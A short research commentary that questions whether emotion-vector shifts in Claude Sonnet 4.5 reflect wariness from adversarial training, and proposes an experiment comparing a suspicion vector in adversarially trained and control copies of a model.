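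Sonnet 4.5's shift toward brooding and reflection doesn't measure wariness, since someone can be gloomy or reflective and still believe everything they hear. A suspicious model might also become more exasperated with people, but Sonnet 4.5 became less so. It may just have learned to reply more soberly than the internet text it was first trained on.

The emotion vectors aren't designed to measure a lasting disposition either. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text at that moment, which may be a story character's emotion. A higher average could mean that the model brings up sad or serious subjects more often. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

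The result also covers all of Sonnet 4.5's post-training, not adversarial training alone. The method could still be very useful for comparing an adversarially trained copy of a model with a control copy trained without attacks. Researchers could build a vector for suspicion from the starting model, check that it responds more to dubious claims than to sad ones, and measure it in both copies on the same ordinary conversations. They could then weaken the vector in the adversarially trained copy. If that copy then relied on users' claims as readily as the control does, the vector would have a causal link to the behaviour, which no questionnaire score for trust yet has.
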